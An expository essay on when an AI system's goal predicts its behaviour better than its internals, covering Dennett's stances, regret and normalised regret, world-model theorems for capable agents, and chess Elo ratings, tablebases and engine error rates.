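# How close an AI system is to optimal, and when its goal predicts it better than its internals

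## Two ways to predict an AI system, and what "optimal" means

People can predict what an AI system will do by working out which action would best serve its goal, or by tracing how its parts turn an input into an output. Prediction from the goal should get more reliable as systems get more capable, since anyone who correctly calculated the best action could predict a system that always took it.

Chess is the standard example. The chess engine Stockfish is stronger than any human even on old or low-end computers, according to its developers' announcement of version 18 in January 2026. Someone watching it play a match against a grandmaster can be very confident that it will win, but usually cannot predict its next move.

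That observer is using *objective-based prediction* (or goal-based prediction), which means forecasting what a system does by working out what would best serve its goal. *Mechanism-based prediction* means forecasting from the system's internal workings, such as its code or, in a neural network, its weights (the numbers that training sets) and activations (the values its units take on a given input). A person could in principle predict Stockfish's move this way by stepping through the program. *Behaviour-trained prediction* fits a statistical model to the system's past behaviour, such as a large file of its games, and uses neither its goal nor its internals.

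The first question is how to measure a system's distance from the best possible behaviour. A common measure is regret, the value a policy loses compared with the best available policy. A policy is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. The second question is whether there is a *crossover point*, a level of capability above which objective-based prediction is more accurate than mechanism-based prediction.

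### Dennett's three stances

The distinction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways a person playing against a chess computer might predict its moves. A player taking the *physical stance* would follow the electrical energy through the circuits until a move came out. This would work in principle, but Dennett thought it pointless labour. A player taking the *design stance* would follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. A player taking the *intentional stance* would treat the machine as a rational agent with goals and information, and expect it to make the most rational move.

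Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. He thought a human opponent's best hope was to work out the best move and expect the computer to play it. He also said that the intentional stance is useful when there is reason to think the system's design is optimal and reason to doubt that the other two stances are practical. This rule is close to the idea of a crossover point.

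In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described a contest between a Martian, who can predict everything from the motion of particles, and an ordinary human. Both overhear a telephone call in which a husband tells his wife that he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to buy wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that averts a collision five miles away. So a crossover point, where predicting from the goal starts to beat predicting from the mechanism, can exist only for a forecaster with limited time, computing power and understanding.

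Dennett's stances do not fit modern AI perfectly. Mechanism-based prediction covers the physical stance, and also the design stance if the forecaster is reading the program. But nobody wrote a neural network's functional parts one by one, so describing its design usually means describing what its developers trained it to do, which is a statement about an objective. *Making the "stance" explicit*, an online essay, distinguishes explanations based on which neurons fired, what the system's function is, and what it believes and wants. It also repeats a warning from the researcher Alex Turner that training a system with a reward signal does not imply that the system has reward as its goal, or has any goal. An objective-based forecaster therefore has to specify an objective, and may pick the wrong one.

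### Actions, outcomes and failures

The chess observer could predict the result but not the move, so it makes little sense to ask how predictable a system is without saying what to predict.

Dennett listed several ways an intentional prediction of a chess machine's next move can go wrong. The forecaster may not know what information or goals the machine has, the goals may not single out one best move, or the forecaster may be a worse player than the machine. The method still rules out most moves. Dennett estimated that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, and sometimes one is so clearly the least bad that a forecaster can name it. Coarser predictions are more reliable. Nobody can work out a stock trader's exact trades from the wish to make money, but it may be quite safe to predict that the trader will not buy utilities today.

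An outcome can be much easier to predict than the actions that lead to it. In the 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a weak chess player who tries to guess the moves of Garry Kasparov, then those of a lesser grandmaster. The weak player can only look for the best move, so the guesses are the same for both. The belief that Kasparov is better affects the player's forecast of who will win. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. That confidence requires knowing that the friend wants to get there, plans competently and knows the roads, but not where the journey starts.

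*Vingean uncertainty*, an article named for the novelist Vernor Vinge, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves on every turn, and a second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The observer's forecast of each move is the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably better than the observer realised, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer can hold both forecasts only because nobody can compute how all those move probabilities play out over a whole game. In a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, an ordinary adult knows the best play and can predict a perfect player's moves about as well as its results, except when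 several moves are equally good.

Predicting a system from its objective works worst when the system fails. In Dennett's example, an owner can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its purpose, but needs physics to predict what it will do when someone pumps it full of liquid helium. Dennett distinguished malfunctions, which make predictions from the design stance fail, from weaknesses in the design, which make predictions from the intentional stance fail even when nothing has broken. As a forecaster finds more of these weaknesses, predicting from the intentional stance gets more cumbersome, until the forecaster stops assuming the system is rational and goes back to predicting from its design.

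The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, reprinted from 1981) that the intentional stance idealises rationality and so leaves no room for ordinary mistakes. An astronaut might set the controls wrongly because he made a slip in a hand calculation or forgot about the asteroid he could see through the window. Everyone understands these explanations, yet an ideally rational agent could make neither mistake. Dennett had suggested that when a prediction fails, people first look for missing information or an unusual goal. Stich's counterexample is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives two cents too little in change. People would first assume that the boy is not very good at sums yet, rather than that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or is a cheat.

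Stich thought Dennett could reply in two ways. He could take a "hard line", keeping the ideal and leaving lapses to the other stances. Or he could take a "soft line", building models of imperfect agents, with particular defects of memory or reasoning, and observing which one fits. Dennett was uneasy about the soft line, and compared it to a new chess rule that would count a game as legal if it had no more than a fixed number of illegal moves. Stich preferred the soft line to the hard one, but wanted to drop the ideal entirely. He thought people predict others by comparing them with themselves.

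The soft line looks like the better choice for prediction, but the forecaster has to learn about each defect by watching the system. The more defects the model includes, the more its predictions depend on past behaviour and the less they depend on the goal. Dennett partly conceded this in a footnote that Stich quotes. People do predict lapses (he'll forget about your knight once you move the queen), but they do so by using rough generalisations about human frailty, which is an informal kind of behaviour-trained prediction.

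Hochstein (2012), in *Minds, models and mechanisms*, gives a more modest defense of predictions from beliefs and desires. He compares them to Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve, which predict the pulse well without describing what produces it. Such models often work only in a limited range of conditions, such as normal functioning, but Hochstein sees no reason to discard them because of this limit. Still, good predictions inside the range are weak evidence about what happens outside it.

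### Scoring a forecast

Comparing methods requires a score. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the forecaster's top choice is what happened. *Log loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to an engine's three plausible moves, A, B and C.

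| Move the engine plays | Probability in the forecast | Top choice correct? | Log loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | yes | 0.51 |
| B | 0.3 | no | 1.20 |
| C | 0.1 | no | 2.30 |

B and C count equally as mistakes under accuracy, but log loss is almost twice as high for C because the forecaster had nearly ruled it out.

A second, bolder forecaster gives the same moves probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. If the engine plays A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10% over many such positions, both forecasters have an accuracy of 60%, but their average log losses are 0.90 and 1.25, so the overconfident one does worse. This happens because log loss is strictly proper, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define to mean that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true distribution. *Proper scoring rules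 for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that the forecasting site Metaculus uses logarithmic scores. Some authors leave out the minus sign, in which case higher is better.

Log loss works poorly for the simplest form of objective-based prediction. A forecaster who computes the best move and gives it probability 1 incurs an infinite loss the first time the engine plays something else. To use log loss, the forecaster first has to turn a judgement about which moves are good into probabilities, for example by giving substantial probability to moves that are nearly as good as the best. There are many ways to do that, and a poor choice can lead to a bad score even when the forecaster is right about the system's goal.

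### What has to be settled before anything is "optimal"

Predicting a system from its objective assumes that the system is close to optimal. "Optimal" has a definite meaning only after we specify the objective, the situations to average over, the information the system has, and the computation it may use.

The objective matters even where it seems obvious. Dennett justified assuming that living things are rational by appealing to natural selection, which he expected to favour true beliefs. Stich replied that selection favours useful beliefs. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to treat every similar food as poison, though most of it is harmless. Its thinking is poor if the objective is true belief, even though it may be excellent for survival.

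The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give a formal account that covers all four. A utility function U assigns a number to each possible history of the world. It sits outside the agent and defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. The designer also has a set of environments, each with a probability p(E). The value of a policy f is its average utility over them:

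V(f) = Σ p(E) · V(f, E)

If the probabilities change, the best policy may change too. For example, a chess policy that earns the most points against human grandmasters might set traps that would be pointless against a perfect opponent. The policy can depend only on what the agent has observed so far, so a poker player who folds the winning hand may still have played optimally given the cards she could see.

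Russell and Subramanian call an agent *perfectly rational* if it follows the policy with the highest value among all conceivable policies. No real machine can do this except in trivial environments, because choosing takes time. Their example is chess under tournament rules on an ordinary personal computer. A program could find the ideal move by searching every line of play to the end, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time. Optimising the deliberation separately for each move does not solve this, because working out how best to deliberate also takes time.

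Their alternative is *bounded optimality*. A program is bounded optimal for a machine M if no other program that can run on M has a higher value in the given environments. Such a program always exists. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold a vast but finite number of programs, so at least one of them has the best expected results at chess, though nobody knows which.

One of their examples shows how the best program can differ from the best action. A machine has three decision rules, and each takes some time to recommend an action of a certain quality. Rule 1 takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, rule 2 takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and rule 3 takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 6 seconds, the best program runs only rule 2, because rule 3 would finish too late. If the deadline instead falls at random between 0 and 10 seconds,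 and the machine uses the best answer it has finished by then, running the rules in order gives an average quality of 0.25. Running only rule 3, which recommends the best action, gives an average of 0.21, because it finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time.

Even by this more forgiving standard, a program can beat every human without being optimal. Against version 18, Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost. If both ran on equal hardware, as they normally do in engine tests, version 18 was not the best program for its machine, at least against that kind of opponent. The result does not show how much better than version 19 a program could be.

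A forecaster who uses a far larger computer to find the ideal chess move will sometimes mispredict an engine that plays as well as its own machine allows, because even the best program for that machine will choose a worse move in some positions. To correct for this, the forecaster has to know how fast the machine is and how much time it has for each move, which is already some knowledge of the mechanism.

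## Regret: how much value a system loses against the best possible policy

For a single decision, regret is

regret = V* − V

where V* is the expected value of the best available choice and V is the expected value of the system's own. Suppose one action succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%. A system that always takes the first has no regret, one that always takes the second has a regret of 0.2, and one that takes the second a quarter of the time has a regret of 0.05. Both values are expected values, so bad luck doesn't add to regret.

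When an action affects later decisions, its value includes everything that follows from it, assuming the best play from then on.

### Regret over many decisions

The standard setting for adding up regret is the bandit problem, which gets its name from slot machines. A player has T pulls to divide among several arms. Each arm pays one coin with some fixed probability, which the player doesn't know. If the best arm pays with probability μ*, the player's cumulative regret is

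R(T) = T·μ* − expected coins won in T pulls

The result depends on the environment E, which here means how often each arm pays. Bayesian regret averages over a prior, which gives each environment a probability p(E):

Bayesian regret = Σ p(E) · R(T, E)

Another approach looks only at the environment where the policy does worst. The minimax-regret policy is the one whose worst case is least bad:

minimax regret = min over policies of (max over environments of R(T, E))

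In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) trace this criterion to Savage's 1951 work and use it to train systems that must handle many versions of an environment.

For example, suppose a player has 100 pulls on a machine with two arms. The left arm pays 60% of the time. The right arm pays either 80% or 50% of the time, and the player doesn't know which. One cautious policy is to pull the right arm ten times, stay with it if it pays at least seven times, and otherwise switch to the left arm for the remaining pulls. This policy abandons an 80% right arm 12% of the time and keeps a 50% one 17% of the time. The table compares the coins lost under this policy and two simpler ones.

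| Policy | Right arm pays 80% | Right arm pays 50% | Bayesian regret, both equally likely | Bayesian regret, 10% chance of the good arm | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always left | 20 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Always right | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Ten trial pulls | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The trial policy is the best of the three in the worst case, and also if both environments are equally likely. If the player has good reason to think the right arm is probably bad, ignoring that arm is slightly better. A forecaster who knows the player wants coins therefore also needs to know the player's prior.

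These figures compare the player with someone who knew from the start which arm was better. No player without that knowledge can have zero regret in both environments, so some regret is unavoidable while learning and doesn't mean the player chose badly.

Regret can also be defined for games against an opponent who exploits every weakness, and for systems that output probabilities, where it is measured in log loss.

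### Comparing regret across tasks

Raw regret is in the units of the task. If the arms paid a hundred coins instead of one, every figure in the table would be a hundred times larger, although the player would have done exactly the same things. A common remedy is to divide by the gap between random play and the best play:

normalised regret = (V* − V) / (V* − V_random)

Normalised regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for a random one. In the example, the trial policy loses about the same number of coins in both environments. But pulling arms at random loses 10 coins when the right arm is good and only 5 when it is bad, so the trial policy's normalised regret is 0.22 in the first case and 0.51 in the second. Always pulling left when the right arm is good has a normalised regret of 2, twice that of pulling at random.

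The scale depends on how bad random play is. Random steering would be disastrous in a car, so even a poor driver would score close to 0, barely distinguishable from an excellent one. For tasks where the system either succeeds or fails, some researchers instead measure how far it falls short of the best achievable success rate, as a fraction of that rate, 1 − V/V*. A system that succeeds 72% of the time when the best possible rate is 80% scores 1 − 0.72/0.80 = 0.1.

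All of these formulas need V*, but nobody knows the best policy for most interesting tasks. Comparing a system with a stronger one, as with the two versions of Stockfish, gives only a lower bound on its regret.

A useful upper bound on regret is harder to find. Rigter and colleagues derive one for a system that learns a model of its environment and then plans perfectly within the model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ. The regret is at most 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the model's average error, measured along the path where the model is worst. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 39,600, while the most any policy could earn in total is 100. The bound therefore rules out any amount of regret only if the model's error is below about 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Measuring this error requires knowing the true environment,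 so Rigter and colleagues have to estimate it.

### What low regret implies about actions

Even when a forecaster knows that a system's regret is low, it may be hard to predict what the system will do. This depends on the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. Suppose the gap is at least G at every decision and the system's average regret per decision is r. Every wrong action costs at least G, and right actions cost nothing, so

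r ≥ G × (share of wrong actions)

and the share of wrong actions is at most r/G.

If r = 0.01 and G = 0.1, at most 10% of the system's actions are wrong, so a forecaster who correctly works out the best action will be right at least 90% of the time. If G is 0.001, the bound is 1,000%, which puts no limit on how often the system is wrong. The system could choose the second-best action every time, losing 0.001 of value each time, and its regret would still be only a tenth of the limit.

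A forecaster who knows that a system has low regret can always predict roughly how much value it will get, but can predict its actions only where the best action is worth much more than the alternatives. This is one reason the chess observer can be confident about the result but unsure about the move.

With only two actions, the relation is exact. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, measures regret as the fraction of the best success rate that the system loses, and shows that

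regret = (probability of the wrong action) × (gap in success rates) / (better success rate)

Suppose a system bets on whether an event will happen. If the event has a 75% chance and the system's regret is 0.05, it bets on the less likely outcome 7.5% of the time. If the event has a 51% chance, a system that always bets on the less likely outcome has a regret of only 0.039.

Most tasks involve a sequence of decisions, and low regret over the whole sequence is weaker evidence about any one of them. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, derive a bound for this case. Suppose a system's total regret is at most ε, it reaches a certain state at step t with probability at least ρ, and the good actions there beat all the others by at least G. The probability that it takes a bad action in that state is then at most

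ε / (ρ · γᵗ · G)

If the system reaches the state only half the time, the bound doubles. For rare situations it soon exceeds 1 and becomes uninformative, which matters most when mistakes there are serious. However, this version allows for several good actions, so a forecaster can predict that a system will choose one of three strong moves without predicting which one.

### What success at many goals reveals

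Dennett noted that to work out a system's best action, a forecaster also has to know what information the system has. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system with low regret across many goals must have fairly accurate information about its environment.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a state to reach or an action to take, now, next or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these, whose length is the goal's *depth*, and it can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal could be to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

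A *bounded goal-conditioned agent* is a policy that takes a goal as an input and, for every goal up to depth n, succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability, where δ is called the failure rate. If a perfect agent would achieve such a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to achieve it at least 45% of the time. The definition puts no conditions on how the agent works or how it was trained.

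Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can compute an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.024 if it can handle goals of depth 1,001. The same bounds hold for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 if the goals it can handle are about nine times as deep.

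The estimate comes from either-or goals. For example, a robot might have to press one of two buttons before pushing a sticky door 20 times, where each push has a 30% chance of opening the door. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. An optimal robot presses blue when k is 5, because the door has a 58% chance of opening more than five times. It presses red when k is 6, because the chance of six openings or fewer is 61%. The questioner raises k until the robot switches to red, and estimates the door's chance of opening on each push as (6 − ½)/20, or 0.275. A robot with a failure rate of 0.3 might already switch at k = 5, which would give 0.225. It couldn't switch much earlier or later, because one button would then be so much better that pressing the other would exceed the robot's failure rate.

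The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P = 0.01, the allowed error at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is 0.015, which is larger than P, so an agent could meet the standard while acting as though the event never happened. Richens and colleagues point out that if the failure rate is above zero or the depth is finite, there can be low-probability transitions that the agent doesn't have to learn. A forecaster can therefore assume that a capable general agent is well informed about common events, but can't assume this for events that happen one time in a thousand.

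A short-sighted agent's policy does not constrain the transition probabilities of its environment. Richens and colleagues prove this for an agent that is optimal at goals it must reach immediately after its first action. Its policy shows only which action is best for each goal. The same policy would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have identical effects, because every choice would be equally good, and a given transition there could have any probability from 0 to 1.

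This proof depends on ties, which have probability zero under a uniform prior over environments. Using that prior, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) show in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that a policy that is optimal for a single reward function carries exactly N·log₂M bits of information about an environment with N states and M actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full description of such an environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities, so success at one goal reveals something about the environment, but very little.

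Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment of this size. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then queried them about goals of various depths. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method's estimates still improved with training, with the average error for goals of depth 50 falling from 0.157 to 0.034.

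I would not read too much into this experiment, because the agents already worked by learning a model and planning with it.

The result shows that the method can recover a model from the outside, but not that agents without an explicit model contain one. The errors are also fairly large. The probabilities of an action's 20 possible outcomes add up to 1, so they average 0.05. If the error is averaged over all of these outcomes, as the paper's appendix describes, guessing zero every time would give an error of 0.05. That is lower than the method's error at depth 50 for agents with 4,000 training steps or fewer.

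### Information in the policy and its location in the network

The theorem is about the agent's policy, not its internals, so a planner that simulates the environment and a lookup table that lists the same choices would produce identical estimates. Richens and colleagues therefore claim that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the model's form.

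A neural network's activations determine its policy, so the information must be in the activations. Good performance doesn't show which neurons carry it or how the network uses it. Someone predicting the network's behavior from its mechanism would still have to find that out.

### Agents that randomise, see only part of the world or specialise

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never randomises and can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions, as long as the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always get at least half the best success rate, and nothing could be learned from its choices.

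The result holds even if all the states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. After the agent's first choice, moving at random achieves these goals as well as any policy could, so only the first choice requires knowledge. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in such an environment would not need to know any transition probabilities.

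It is also unrealistic to assume that the agent does reasonably well at every goal. Nayebi requires only low average regret, which is closer to how real systems behave, but the error bound then includes a term proportional to the average regret that doesn't shrink with deeper goals.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a deterministic policy depends only on the goal and the current state, and is not optimal, it cannot stay within any fixed failure rate below 1 on goals of every depth. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, their bound on the error is 0.037, about half the 0.075 from Richens and colleagues. At depth 10,001, the Richens bound is tighter, at 0.007 against 0.031. The test takes the true transition probability as an input, so it is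 only useful to an auditor who already knows the environment well.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a related result, that agents carrying out intentions expressed in language must have at least a partial world model, covering the states and actions that matter for what the user wants.

### Agents with memory

Yamin and colleagues ask what an agent has to remember if nobody tells it which environment it is in. Suppose two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there. An agent with low enough regret in both must usually take the right action in each. If its memory were the same in both, it would act the same way, so its memory has to differ.

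One test of this used a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach either the upper or the lower end. In one version, the up and down controls are swapped, which the agent can discover only by trying them. A network without memory succeeded 19% of the time. Committing to either branch would have succeeded 50% of the time, but the network often hovered at the fork or went back into the corridor until time ran out. Networks with some form of memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time.

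Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell from a network's internal activity at the fork whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit, the classifier did no better than chance because the agent had no evidence yet. On later visits, it was right at least 97% of the time for the networks with memory and 50% of the time for the network without memory. The regret argument had established that the information must be in memory, but reading it required a classifier with access to the network's internals.

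One network succeeded only 78% of the time even though it had a recurrent memory and received a label showing whether the controls were swapped. High regret can therefore come from failing to use information as well as from lacking it, and a forecaster who sees only the regret cannot tell which.

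## Ratings and error rates measured against perfect play

In games, researchers can partly get around not knowing the best policy by rating a player on its results against other players, or by counting its mistakes in positions where a computer has worked out the result of perfect play.

### Elo ratings

Most chess ratings use the Elo system. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. A player with rating R_A has an expected score per game against an opponent with rating R_B of

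E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. According to *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016), most amateurs have ratings between 1000 and 2000, and usually fewer than five people in the world are rated above 2800.

After a game, a player's rating changes by a constant K times the difference between the actual and the expected score. If K is 16, a player rated 400 points above their opponent gains about 1.5 points for a win and loses about 14.5 for a defeat.

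The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change none of its predictions. A rating therefore has meaning only within a pool of players who have played one another. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) rated a game-playing program by matching it against its own earlier versions, starting from a rating of 1,000. They warn against comparing those ratings with ratings from other pools.

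A single number also can't represent strategies that beat each other in a circle. If A scores 75% against B, B against C, and C against A, and they all play each other equally often, all three end up with the same rating and the formula predicts an even contest for every pairing. A high rating doesn't rule out a bad matchup either. In Go, simple strategies designed against a particular superhuman program can defeat it, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr note in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023).

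The ratings of near-perfect players are close together if the game has many draws. Suppose chess is a draw when both sides play perfectly, and a strong player faces a perfect opponent. The player can't win, so the average score S is half the share of games the player draws, and the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀((1 − S)/S).

| Losses per 1,000 games, the rest draws | Average score | Points below perfect play |
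| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.25 | 191 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 35 |
| 10 | 0.495 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.4995 | 0.35 |

Cutting losses tenfold, from ten in a thousand games to one, adds only about three rating points. Engine testers often spread the results out by starting from openings that favour one side, and they play each opening twice with the engines swapping sides. The size of the rating gap then depends on which openings they choose.

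### Estimates of the rating of perfect chess

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, rate players by the quality of their moves instead of their game results. A chess engine first evaluates each reasonable move. A statistical model then describes how sensitive a player is to small differences in value and how consistently the player avoids poor moves.

Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, fitted this model to games from 2006 to 2009 and calculated how much value players at each level would lose per move on a fixed set of positions. The average loss, on a scale based on the value of a pawn, fell from 0.0883 for players with a rating of 2200 to 0.0572 at 2700. A straight line through the results gives

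rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average loss

so a player who never lost any value would have a rating of 3571. This extends the line almost 900 points beyond the strongest players in the data. It also treats the engine's judgement as correct, and the engine was Rybka 3, searching to a modest depth.

Regan supports the figure with a separate argument. If a player rated 2800 drew one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, the average score would be 0.01, which corresponds to a rating gap of 798 points and puts perfect play just under 3600. But nobody knows how often such a player would draw. One draw in 500 would put perfect play at 4000, which is about the figure that ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* gives for an essentially unbeatable machine.

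Regan still put the ceiling at 3500 or 3600 in *truth from zero* (2017), though he acknowledged that many others thought this too low. The blog post was about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and beat Stockfish that year. By August 2021, Stockfish 14 was rated 3555 on popular engine lists, according to Zhou and Riis, though engines on those lists mostly play other engines rather than people.

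Perfect play also has no single rating. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is perfect, including moves that give a weak opponent no chance to go wrong. A perfect player that chose at random among the drawing moves would draw many games that a perfect player that set traps would win, so their ratings could be far apart.

### Solved games and tablebases

In a game like chess, with no chance and no hidden information, every position has a *minimax value*, the result if both sides play perfectly from there. In chess this is a win, draw or loss for the player to move.

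Working backwards from the end of a game gives the value of each position under perfect play. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing an empty pile has lost. Piles of one and two are wins for the player to move, who can empty them. A pile of three is a loss, because either move leaves the opponent a winning pile. Continuing in this way gives the value of any pile.

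A *tablebase* gives the result of perfect play for every chess position with few pieces. Its builders begin with the checkmates. They mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. They repeat this until they find no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the builders complete the tables for those positions first.

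The tables grow quickly. The seven-piece tablebases of 2016 took up more than a hundred terabytes, according to Anderson and colleagues. The first free seven-piece tablebase is now available on the chess site Lichess, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

A game is *weakly solved* when someone has found a strategy that guarantees the best result from the starting position, and *strongly solved* when the best move is known in every legal position. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007, and Hiroki Takizawa did the same for Othello in 2023. Both games are draws with perfect play. Nobody has solved chess as a whole.

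### How often people blunder

Anderson and colleagues used six-piece tablebases to measure human mistakes. They started with about 200 million online amateur games and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. From these they took every position with at most six pieces in which the player to move wasn't already losing. This gave them 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 at grandmaster level. They defined a *blunder* as a move that worsens the player's minimax value, for example by turning a win into a draw.

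The *blunder potential* of a position is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 16 of 20 legal moves throw away a win, it is 0.8, which is also the chance that a player moving at random would blunder. A simple model fits the data quite well. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. With blunder potential β, this gives

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

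The best fit is c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the grandmasters, which gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Grandmasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The position affected the blunder rate more than the player's skill did. Amateurs rated 1200 blundered less often than amateurs rated 1800 did in positions with a blunder potential 0.2 higher, even though an 1800 player has an expected score of 0.97 against a 1200 player.

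Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict blunders, using a set of decisions of which half were blunders. Measures of the position's difficulty gave 75% accuracy, while the two players' ratings gave only 55%. Adding the ratings and the time left on the clock to the difficulty measures didn't help. Ratings were more useful when the researchers compared players facing the same position, where accuracy averaged 62%.

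In several common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. The players in the published examples had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so they had no reason to give up the win as a gamble. Anderson and colleagues don't explain why this happens. A forecaster who assumed a better player is always more likely to find the right move would be wrong in these positions.

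### Leela Chess Zero against tablebases

Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, ran a similar test on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Leela's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores the most promising continuations. The researchers tested a strong network and one from very early in training, each alone and with a small search of 400 simulations per move. As in the human study, a mistake is a move that changes the result, so a move that wins slowly still counts as correct.

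With the search, the strong network made no mistakes in any three-piece position. The table shows the error rates over 20.6 million positions from six types of four-piece endgame.

| Network | Rating in self-play | Errors without search | Errors with 400 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 1717 | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 3062 | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network with search made 714 mistakes, or about one in every 29,000 positions. The test covered every non-trivial position in each endgame. Most of these would hardly ever come up in a real game, so the error rate in real games could be higher or lower.

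The strong network without search generally made more errors on types of position that are rare in the tablebase. When a queen faces a rook, for example, only 3.4% of the test positions are draws, and the network made errors in about 2% of those, far more often than in the wins. Leela may have trained less on the rarer types, but Haque and colleagues didn't check its training games.

A small amount of search can also lead the engine to a worse move. In one position the network ranked the winning move first, but in every search of up to 1,600 simulations the engine chose a move that only drew. It settled on the winning move after about 2,700.

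*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines' networks without search in endgames with three to five pieces. Stockfish's network made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela's. But Stockfish's network did better in the three-piece endgames and most of the five-piece ones, so the overall rates depend on the mix of endgames.

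### Forced wins that strong programs miss

Even a long search can miss a forced checkmate. Zhou and Riis describe a position with a forced checkmate in five moves, taken from a game between Leela and Stockfish. Leela's network preferred a different first move, and Leela still hadn't found the mate after searching more than a million positions. They expect a conventional chess engine would find it almost instantly.

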